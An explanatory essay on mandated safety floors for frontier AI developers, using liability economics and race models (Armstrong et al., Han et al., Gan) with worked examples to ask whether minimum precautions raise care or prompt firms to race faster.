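# Mandated minimum precautions and how racing AI firms respond to them

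## What is a mandated safety floor, and how much care is efficient?

A mandated safety floor is the minimum amount of a specified precaution that every firm covered by a law must take. Firms may do more than the minimum. Building codes work this way, and governments have begun to apply the idea to companies that build advanced AI.

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Suppose a law requires all of them to do a set amount of safety testing before releasing a model. The companies comply, but each still gains from having the best model first. How much the law achieves depends on how they respond. They may end up about as careful as society would want, or they may make up the lost time in ways the law does not cover, such as starting work on the next model sooner.

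Precaution, or care, means anything a developer does, at the expense of money or time, to lower the chance or size of harm. A race is competition in which a firm's reward depends on arriving before its rivals, and a lead is the distance between the most capable developer and the next one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes these terms in a model of two firms that share a risk of disaster. Each firm picks a speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the lead is the gap between the two firms' capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead measures a head start in months.

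### Efficient care

More precaution is not always better, because it uses up resources and each further dollar tends to buy less safety than the last. Economists handle this with a formula that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out at the start of a survey of accident law. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of harm, and H the size of the harm. Society's expected cost is

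x + p(x)H

and efficient care is the x that makes this sum smallest. At that point one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)H = 1, where p′(x) is the (negative) change in probability that an extra dollar brings.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could do $10 billion of damage. If the developer spends x million dollars on precautions, the chance of harm is p(x) = 1/(10 + x), which is 10 percent when it spends nothing. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

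| Care ($ million) | Chance of harm | Expected harm ($ million) | Cost to society ($ million) | Cost to a firm that bears a quarter of the harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 15 | 4% | 400 | 415 | 115 |
| 40 | 2% | 200 | 240 | 90 |
| 90 | 1% | 100 | 190 | 115 |
| 190 | 0.5% | 50 | 240 | 202.5 |

Society's cost is lowest when the firm spends $90 million on care. Spending $190 million would halve the remaining risk, but the extra $100 million would prevent only $50 million of expected harm. So efficient care leaves some risk, in this example a 1 percent chance of a very bad outcome.

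Nobody has measured p(x) for frontier AI, so any numerical estimate of efficient care has to assume one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) does this for the whole US economy. Jones starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With a life valued at $10 million, the efficient amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. When Jones drew the inputs at random 10 million times, the mean efficient amount was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending barely worked. Making the spending a fifth as effective as in his starting case is enough to reduce the efficient amount to zero.

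That spread is too wide for a legislator to use in deciding how high to set a floor, but it does suggest that more should be spent. As Jones told Gilson (2026), "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His calculation also takes the development of AI as given and covers only how much to spend on making it safe, with no term for speed.

### Why a firm stops too early

A firm weighs its own costs, and it rarely bears all of H. Shavell analyzes an injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm. The injurer cannot lose more than y, so under a rule that makes it pay for any harm it causes, it adds care only until −p′(x)y = 1. In the example, a developer with $2.5 billion of assets bears a quarter of the harm, as shown in the last column of the table. Its own cost is lowest at $40 million of care, where the chance of harm is 2 percent, twice the efficient level.

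With AI the mismatch could be far larger, since the harm from a catastrophe could be many times the value of any company. A developer that bore one hundredth of the harm in the example would spend nothing on care. Companies can also spend too little on preventing everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, and finds that it may invest too little in safety because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit.

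A race adds another reason, which has nothing to do with who pays for the harm. Testing takes time, and delay improves a rival's chance of arriving first. Suppose that each million dollars of care also lowers the developer's expected winnings by $3 million. A million dollars of care now costs it four, and it stops at $15 million, with a 4 percent chance of harm. Even a developer that bore all $10 billion would stop at $40 million. Society as a whole does not lose those winnings, because a rival collects them. (Delay may also postpone benefits to the public. That would be a true social cost and would lower the efficient level of care somewhat; the example leaves it out.)

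*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats the same pressure as a budgeting problem. In the paper's account, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a larger share of the total goes to speed when the industry is divided among more firms. Jones, in the interview with Gilson, compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing but all end up worse off.

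The basic case for a floor is that a legal minimum of $90 million would raise the racing developer's spending on precautions from $15 million to the efficient level, and because the minimum also binds its rivals, no firm falls behind by complying. Formal race models are needed to determine whether this still holds when firms can respond in other ways.

### Why not simply make firms pay?

A mandated safety floor sets the minimum precautions firms must take before any harm occurs. Liability lets firms choose their precautions but makes them pay damages if they cause harm. A corrective tax also lets them choose, but charges them for the expected harm in advance, whether or not an accident follows.

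*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between regulation and liability on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first factor favours liability, because developers know their own models better than any agency does. The second and third favour a floor, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and the worst ones might leave nobody to bring a suit. A tax on expected harm would avoid the problem of limited assets, since expected harm at efficient care in the example is only $100 million, which the developer can afford. But the government would have to estimate p(x).

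A floor requires that too, and the regulator must also judge what precautions cost. If the agency in the example demands too much care, at $190 million, society's cost is $240 million, the same as if it had set no floor and a developer outside a race had spent $40 million on care. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself, because regulators know too little and the threat of damages is too weak. Using both is generally better.

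### How carefully, and how much

A firm decides how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a standard of care corrects only the first decision. In his example, drivers who take due care under a negligence rule owe nothing when they hit a pedestrian. But careful driving still causes some accidents, so every extra mile adds a risk to pedestrians that the driver ignores, and people drive too much. Similarly, competition among taxi businesses pushes fares down to the cost of running a cab carefully. Those fares leave out the harm from the remaining accidents, so passengers take too many rides.

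Let z be the amount of the activity, b(z) the benefit from it, and x* the efficient care per unit. The activity is at its efficient level when the benefit of one more unit, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)H, the cost of care plus the harm that care does not prevent. Someone who only has to meet the standard continues until b′(z) = x*.

Suppose the law fixes care at $90 million per model for the developer with $2.5 billion of assets. If the developer would have to pay for harm up to the limit of its assets, each model costs it $115 million, which is the $90 million plus a quarter of the remaining expected harm. The cost to society is $190 million. So even though the developer follows the law and takes the right amount of care on each model, it will build any model worth more than $115 million to it, including those worth less than $190 million, which society would be better off without.

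Regulation usually has this gap. As Shavell pointed out in the 2005 survey, the state may require a factory to install smoke scrubbers without requiring it to produce less. For an AI developer, the counterpart of output is speed, meaning how much computing power goes into making models more capable and how soon one generation follows another. A law that sets testing requirements for each model does not limit either.

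The parallel is loose in two places. First, Shavell's survey treats a car's speed as an example of care and the number of miles driven as the activity. Shavell does, however, extend the argument to any behaviour that the standard omits, often because the authorities cannot observe it or work out the right amount. Second, a standard can cover speed, as a speed limit does for cars, and in principle a common rule on speed could do the same for AI development.

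The other difference is that driving fewer miles reduces accidents, but developing AI more slowly does not always reduce risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a capable model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Delay gives safety researchers time to reduce both dangers, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add risk. So the case for treating speed as dangerous depends on how much they learn in the extra time.

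### Inputs, procedures and outcomes

A floor can apply to what a developer puts in, the steps it follows, or the result. How fast the developer can still move depends heavily on which of these the law regulates.

A floor on inputs might require a minimum number of hours of testing or a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Inspectors with access to the records can measure these inputs, but effort is a poor measure of safety, and the developer decides what to cut to meet the floor. In Gan's baseline scenario, a lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. If a law raised the safety share to 25 percent, the lab could take all 20 percentage points from customers and leave capability research unchanged.

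Floors on procedures require audits, published safety plans or outside review. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, consists of such steps: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it is not a floor, though Congress could make it one. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) proposed binding rules in August. Under its proposal, the government would set adequacy standards for developers' safety frameworks, examine the developers and penalise those that fall short.

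Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour rules that make firms manage their own risks, because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI. But a firm can follow every step such rules require and still choose how much risk to accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. If a law required only a published framework, firms could comply with such documents unchanged.

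An outcome floor caps the risk itself. Gan describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. The developer's evidence could be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. Typically, the developer writes the safety case and an independent party reviews it before a major decision. The nuclear industry already uses safety cases.

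In the worked example, a cap of 1 percent on the chance of harm has the same effect as a floor of $90 million on care. But a cap can also limit speed indirectly, because if hurrying raises the estimated risk, the developer must slow down or spend more on care to stay within the limit. The cap's effect therefore depends on the risk estimate, and for frontier AI the inputs to that estimate are about as uncertain as Jones's simulations suggest. Unless the cap applies to all of a developer's models together, a developer that releases ten models, each within a 1 percent cap, can run a combined risk of nearly 10 percent if the dangers are independent.

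## Can a common floor make racing firms take more care?

The simplest model for testing the basic case for a floor is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They assume that precautions slow a developer down.

### A race that the least careful firm can win

Each developer has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, because nobody else's system gets built.

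A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is between 0 and 1. Developers do not mind who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for them as a disaster. Among companies, a high e describes a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and one has a lead of D. The leader chooses safety s. To win, the follower has to choose a level below s − D, and if it goes only slightly below, its payoff is about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. So the follower undercuts the leader whenever

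s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is its safety level s, so it chooses as much safety as it can without provoking the follower. This is s = D/e, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the firms, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for developers with full information, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on it.

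(If both developers choose at the same moment, there are also equilibria in which the leader's safety is as low as D. In those the follower has set its own safety so low that it would sometimes rather lose than win, which makes them less plausible.)

If neither developer has a lead, the formula gives a safety level of zero. At any shared level above zero, either developer could win by taking slightly less care, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. Disaster is then certain and both get nothing. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 1 − e/2.

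### What the floor does

Now suppose a law forbids any level of safety below f. Two equally capable developers still undercut each other's safety level, but only down to f. Neither wants to go higher, because the other would then win. Both choose exactly f, each still has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster falls from 1 to 1 − f.

The developers also gain from the floor. Each can expect a payoff of f(1 − e/2), where f is the floor and e is enmity, so the payoff rises with the floor. With enmity of 0.5 and a floor of 0.8, it is 0.6, compared with zero in the unregulated race. Equally matched developers would therefore want the law to be as strict as possible. This is one innocent reason for a company to support regulation. A voluntary promise would not have the same effect, because a developer that chose 0.8 on its own would lose to one that chose 0.79.

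The floor has to cover nearly every developer that could win. If it binds two developers and exempts a third that is just as capable, perhaps because the third is in another country, the exempt developer needs only a slightly higher score to win. It therefore sets its safety just under 0.8 and always beats the firms that obey the law. Care hardly falls in this case, but if the law exempts two equally capable developers, they undercut each other until their safety reaches zero and the floor achieves nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments face the same pressure as companies, and that a country sees a greater disadvantage in safety measures that slow development when it thinks others are not adopting them.

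Other assumptions in the model also favor floors. The floor f applies to s, the probability of avoiding disaster, which makes it a floor on outcomes, and the regulator can apparently measure that probability perfectly. Developers can adjust only s, so they cannot make up lost ground in other ways. The result that care rises to exactly f applies to evenly matched rivals; a firm with a lead may already take more care than the law requires.

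### How much do firms know about each other?

The prediction of zero care also depends on both developers knowing that they are equally capable. Armstrong and colleagues also model the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and each developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that capability matters a lot compared with corner-cutting. With n developers, each then chooses a level of care s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

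A given floor is more likely to bind in a more crowded industry. If μ = 1 and e = 1, developers choose a safety level of 0.5 in a race between two and 0.2 in a race between five. A floor of 0.4 would make no difference to the first race but would double the level of care in the second.

In this model, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two developers learn each other's capabilities, because they then know when the race is close, which is when cutting corners helps them most. Rules that make developers publish what their AI systems can do could therefore increase the risk by showing rivals how close they are. However, this result comes from only one model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, as Gan summarises it, finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because they cannot see whether their rivals are holding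 back.

Equally capable firms also do better in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* than in the Armstrong model. Each firm can change speed at any date, so it can react to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. Tied firms both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety knowledge, in which case they race. A floor would add less here than in the one-shot race, because the firms sometimes restrain themselves. But if risk grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety knowledge, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can go.

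Bova and colleagues study a way to raise care without any minimum. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it works like lowering the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, a leader chooses safety of 0.2, the lead divided by the enmity. If the clause halves the effective enmity, the leader chooses 0.4. But when developers are exactly level, which is where a floor has its largest effect, safety stays at zero unless the winner gives everything away.

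### What is the cost of waiting?

Nobody in the Armstrong model benefits from getting AI sooner, because payoffs depend only on who wins and whether the project succeeds. More safety can make a developer lose the race but has no downside for society, so the efficient floor is trivially 1, the maximum. The model shows that a floor can raise care, but it cannot be used to work out how high the floor should be.

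A floor below full safety can be efficient only if earlier arrival has some value. Suppose that full safety would delay AI long enough to lose a fraction k of its value, and that partial safety would lose proportionately less. Society's expected value at safety level s is then s(1 − ks). If k is 0.5 or less, full safety is still best. If k is 0.8, the best level is 1/(2k) = 0.625, which leaves a 37.5 percent chance of disaster. A floor of 1 would then be too strict, since its expected value would be 0.2, compared with 0.31 at the best level. It would still be better than the unregulated race between equals, which has an expected value of zero.

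However, a k of 0.8 is a very large loss. Gan discounts future profits at 3 percent a year, so a delay would have to last more than 50 years to lose 80 percent of the value, and 23 years to lose half. Financial discounting leaves out some losses from waiting, such as the lives that better medicine might have saved in the meantime. But delay justifies a much lower floor only if it is very long or if each year of it forgoes a very large benefit.

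### When is compulsory safety worth it?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race between two developers. The first to complete W rounds of work wins a prize B, and they split it if they finish together. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play moves it forward at speed 1, while unsafe play moves it at a higher speed v and saves the cost of precautions. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything.

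Speed is valuable in Han and colleagues' model because they measure the average payoff per round. A developer that finishes in two thirds of the time gets one and a half times as much per round from the same prize. This measure makes sense if the developer can use the time saved for something equally profitable. If Han and colleagues had counted the prize once, regardless of when it arrived, two safe developers would always do better than two unsafe ones.

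Consider a prize that is large and close, so that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers each get half of B over W rounds. Two unsafe developers get the same half in W/v rounds, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the pair when 1 > (1 − p)v, which means

p > 1 − 1/v.

What developers actually do is another matter. Han and colleagues assume that they copy whoever earns more, an approach known as evolutionary game theory. To see which behaviour spreads, let each kind of developer meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often, and measure payoffs in units of B/W. A safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which finishes first. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)v against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safe play spreads only if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)(3v/2), or

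p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The payoffs below are for one level of risk in each of the three ranges. They are given per developer and per round, in units of B/W.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, against a safe rival | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Unsafe play |
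| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Unsafe play |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Safe play |

At a 60 percent risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each gets a payoff of 0.30 when both could have had 0.50. A law that makes safe play compulsory raises each payoff to 0.50. At 20 percent, the same law leaves them worse off, reducing each payoff from 0.60 to 0.50. At 90 percent, the law changes nothing because developers play safe anyway.

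More competitors widen the range in which the law helps. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, which then wins. The lower threshold stays at 0.33.

That lower threshold offers no reassurance about catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. They also test a version in which a setback hits the safe competitor too, and the thresholds do not change in a short race, but neither version counts losses to people outside the race. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize, a similar calculation would put the lower threshold at about 0.03 instead of 0.33. So the warning that compulsory safety can do harm applies mainly to risks that developers bear themselves, like a failed product.

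When the prize is a long way off, per-round earnings matter more than winning, and firms can be too cautious for their own profits. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1 and nobody monitors the developers. As a group, they would earn more from unsafe play at any risk below 50 percent. But developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move can displace unsafe ones once the risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, caution therefore lowers the group's profits, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking. The same objection about outsiders applies.

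*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI and finds that competition can make them deploy too early or too late. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay too long so that they can learn from a rival's experience. A minimum testing period would address premature deployment but not excessive delay.

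### Penalties have to be large compared with the prize

Every result so far about a floor assumes that firms obey it. Han and colleagues include a simple form of enforcement in which an inspector has some probability of catching a developer that was unsafe in a round, and the developer then loses its earnings for that round. In a short race, the probability of detection appears in neither threshold, because one round's earnings are so small next to the prize that developers can ignore the inspector. Taking away their earnings in later rounds as well does not change the short-race results.

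Developers would have more reason to comply if violators were barred from winning. When the risk of a setback is 60 percent, an unsafe developer has an expected payoff of 0.60 against a safe rival. If inspectors caught and disqualified one violator in five, that payoff would fall to 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 it could get by complying. The required detection rate is low because the gain from cheating is small in this example. If two developers are equally matched in the Armstrong model, cheating by a tiny amount turns an even chance of winning into a certainty, so inspectors would have to catch a much larger share of violators.

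### Does the result survive other kinds of rivalry?

Han and colleagues let every developer compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on networks, where each competed only with its neighbours. This changed almost nothing on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of rivals. But on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few, unsafe play became much less common and there was less need for regulation.

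That could matter for the wider AI industry, where some companies compete in many markets and others in one. It seems less relevant to the frontier, where a handful of companies are building similar general-purpose models and each competes directly with the rest. This is close to the original set-up.

People may also behave differently from the developers in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a version of the race in pairs. In each round, safe play moved a participant one step forward, while unsafe play moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices also raised the winner's chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

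In theory, players do best by starting unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and safe at 90 percent. In practice, unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. When a participant was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

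These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading them as cause and effect. If the patterns hold, they suggest a threat of harm to the firm itself may encourage less care than one would expect, and a common floor might encourage more. By ruling out the first unsafe move, a floor would also remove a rival's reason to respond with one. The experiment did not include a floor, so this is untested.

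### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

A floor looks even more attractive if competition can push firms into a race that they would all prefer to avoid. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can happen when there are enough firms. Below a critical number of competitors, a firm can expect to gain from being the one that achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above that number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

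In an invented example, two firms race for a prize worth 100 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe has a probability of 40 percent and costs each firm 200, whoever causes it. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that drops out while its rival continues can expect −80, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe but can't win the prize. A firm that races with an even chance of winning can expect −50. Both firms therefore race, though both would be better off if neither did.

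A common floor that cut the probability of catastrophe to 10 percent would raise each firm's expected payoff from −50 to 25. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The floor in this example would not stop the race. Winning would now be worth 70, so the firms would have a stronger reason to compete than before.

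One firm's restraint does more good here than in the Armstrong model, where a developer that takes extra care loses to an equally capable rival. According to UChicago Harris, a company that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan quantifies a similar response. When one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. This achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction from a rule that binds all three, so the case for a common constraint remains strong.

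Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list four policies in their abstract: consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry into the race. They do not list a minimum safety share, and limiting resources is a poor substitute for one. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so a cap on computing power could make AGI more dangerous.

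Their set-up does suggest how a minimum share would work. If a firm can spend its resources only on speed and safety, requiring a minimum share for safety also limits the share left for speed. A firm that devotes 80 percent to speed and 20 percent to safety would have to cut speed to 60 percent to meet a safety minimum of 40 percent. A real AI company could avoid that cut by taking computing power from its customers, as in Gan's example.

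## Does a safety floor make firms race faster?

AI firms may be able to meet a safety floor without slowing down, and they might even speed up. A floor that makes development safer also makes speed less dangerous, which weakens one of the few reasons a racing firm has to hold back. Some drivers may similarly go faster in a safer car. The offset is the part of a floor's safety gain that firms undo by speeding up.

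### When racing cancels the whole gain

In an invented example, N firms race for a prize worth 1. Firm i picks a speed x_i, and its chance of winning is x_i/X, where X is the total speed of all the firms. With probability hX there is a disaster and every firm loses everything, so h is the danger that each unit of speed adds. The firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that there is no disaster:

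(x_i/X)(1 − hX) = x_i/X − hx_i

One more unit of speed raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x_i)/X² and costs it h in extra risk. The firm speeds up until the two are equal. If all N firms choose the same speed, this means that

hX = (N − 1)/N.

The left side is the probability of disaster, and the right side depends only on the number of firms. With two firms, the probability is 50 percent no matter how dangerous speed is. If h is 0.5, their total speed is 1. If a safety floor then halves h to 0.25, they double their total speed to 2, and the probability is still 50 percent. With five firms, the probability would be 80 percent, with or without the floor.

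This happens because only relative speed matters for winning. If both firms double their speed, their odds stay the same. Only the danger deters them from going faster, so they speed up until it returns to its old level. The floor doesn't help the firms either, since each still has an expected payoff of 0.25.

Now suppose the law also imposes a speed limit on every firm that holds their total speed to 1. The floor then lowers the probability of disaster to 25 percent and raises each firm's payoff to 0.375. The speed limit would have had no effect by itself, because the firms chose a total speed of 1 before the floor existed. It helps only by stopping them from using the floor's safety gain to go faster.

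The offset is complete here because danger is the firms' only reason to hold back and their speed has no upper limit. If each unit of speed also costs c in chips and staff, total speed X satisfies (h + c)X = (N − 1)/N for N firms, where h is the danger per unit of speed after the floor. The firms then undo a fraction h/(h + c) of the floor's gain. With two firms and c = 0.5, lowering h from 0.5 to 0.25 raises total speed from 0.5 to 0.67, and the probability of disaster falls from 25 to 17 percent. It would have fallen to 12.5 percent at the old speed, so the firms undo a third of the gain.

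A physical limit on speed has a similar effect. If speed has no other drawback but neither firm can go faster than 0.6, their combined speed rises only to 1.2 once the floor is in place. The probability of disaster is then 30 percent, and the firms have undone a fifth of the gain from the floor.

### Gan's model of racing labs

Gan studies how much room AI companies have to speed up, using a model where each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months.

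Progress speeds up as models improve, because they help with the research. Its pace also rises with the square root of the computing power used for capability research, so a lab needs four times as much to double its pace. This limits what a lab can gain by hurrying. A lab that devotes half of its computing power to capability research finishes the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 14.6 months at 95 percent and 22.1 months at 25 percent.

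Throughout the period there is some danger of catastrophe, which Gan interprets mainly as a loss of human control over AI. The hazard in any month is

(danger from using the current model + danger from training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline share, 5 percent of computing power, multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share fivefold, to 25 percent, therefore speeds up learning by only 62 percent. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

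The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k, where k measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. The losers keep some value, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all the labs.

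### The hurdle for one month of delay

Consider a lab deciding whether to arrive a month later. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab did so. With N labs, one lab's delay brings only V/N of this. The delay costs the lab a fraction r of its expected payoff, because the money comes later, where r is the monthly discount rate. It also costs a fraction k(N − 1)p/N through worse odds of winning, where p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as these two costs together, which means

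V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. A lab will slow down only if every lab taking an extra month would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

A speed rule that applies to every lab delays them all together, so none falls behind the others. If the labs chose that rule to maximise their joint payoff, they would count the whole reduction in hazard and weigh it against r alone. Their hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, 1/33 of the racing hurdle.

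### How fast do two, three or four labs go?

The baseline for three labs is an input to the model, because Gan chose k so that the labs would put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. The 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example". The other rows of the table show what happens when Gan changes the number of labs or adds a common rule on speed.

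| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Each extra lab is another rival that could win the prize, and it shrinks the share of the hazard that each lab takes into account. Gan keeps industry risk the same at a given research share when adding labs, so the first three rows isolate the effect of competition. In an alternative version, every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises across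 the cases from one lab to five.

The last row describes a near halt in capability research. It is the shared speed that maximizes the labs' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so the row doesn't estimate the best policy for society. The version that caps the delay at 12 months is closer to current proposals. The cap comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

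Neither competition for the prize nor the shared hazard would make the labs race this fast by itself. If arriving early did not help a lab win, the three labs would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted the full hazard that its own research adds, they would choose 3.1 percent, and the risk would be 33 percent. A tax or liability rule would have to make each lab act roughly as if it bore that full hazard.

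Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both causes in the model, because no lab could get ahead and every lab's research would advance the whole industry. Real open-source releases are very different. They often come late and leave out private research, and foreign rivals can read them.

### What happens when every lab must do more safety research?

Gan next imposes a higher safety share on all three labs. The extra safety knowledge lowers the remaining hazard, so at the labs' old speed a month of delay prevents less than before. The racing hurdle is still 8.3 percent, so the labs speed up.

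| Required safety share | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research when labs respond | Risk when labs respond | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | about 65% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | about 46% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Gan does not give the second column for the two higher floors, but it follows from the model's equations. At a constant speed, the 25 percent floor would cut the risk by about 29 percentage points. But the labs respond by speeding up, which shortens the takeoff period from 18 to about 16 months, and the risk falls by only 21 points. The faster pace therefore offsets about a quarter of the reduction, and about the same share for the 10 percent floor.

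In this model, a floor makes firms race faster but still leaves everyone safer. The comparison with 4.1 percent understates the floor's effect, because nearly all of that reduction comes from nearly halting capability research, which lowers the risk to 5.8 percent even without a floor. A floor of 25 percent does almost as well as the common rule that allows a year of delay, under which the risk is 47 percent. Holding capability research at its old 50 percent, as in the example with two firms, would preserve the floor's full gain.

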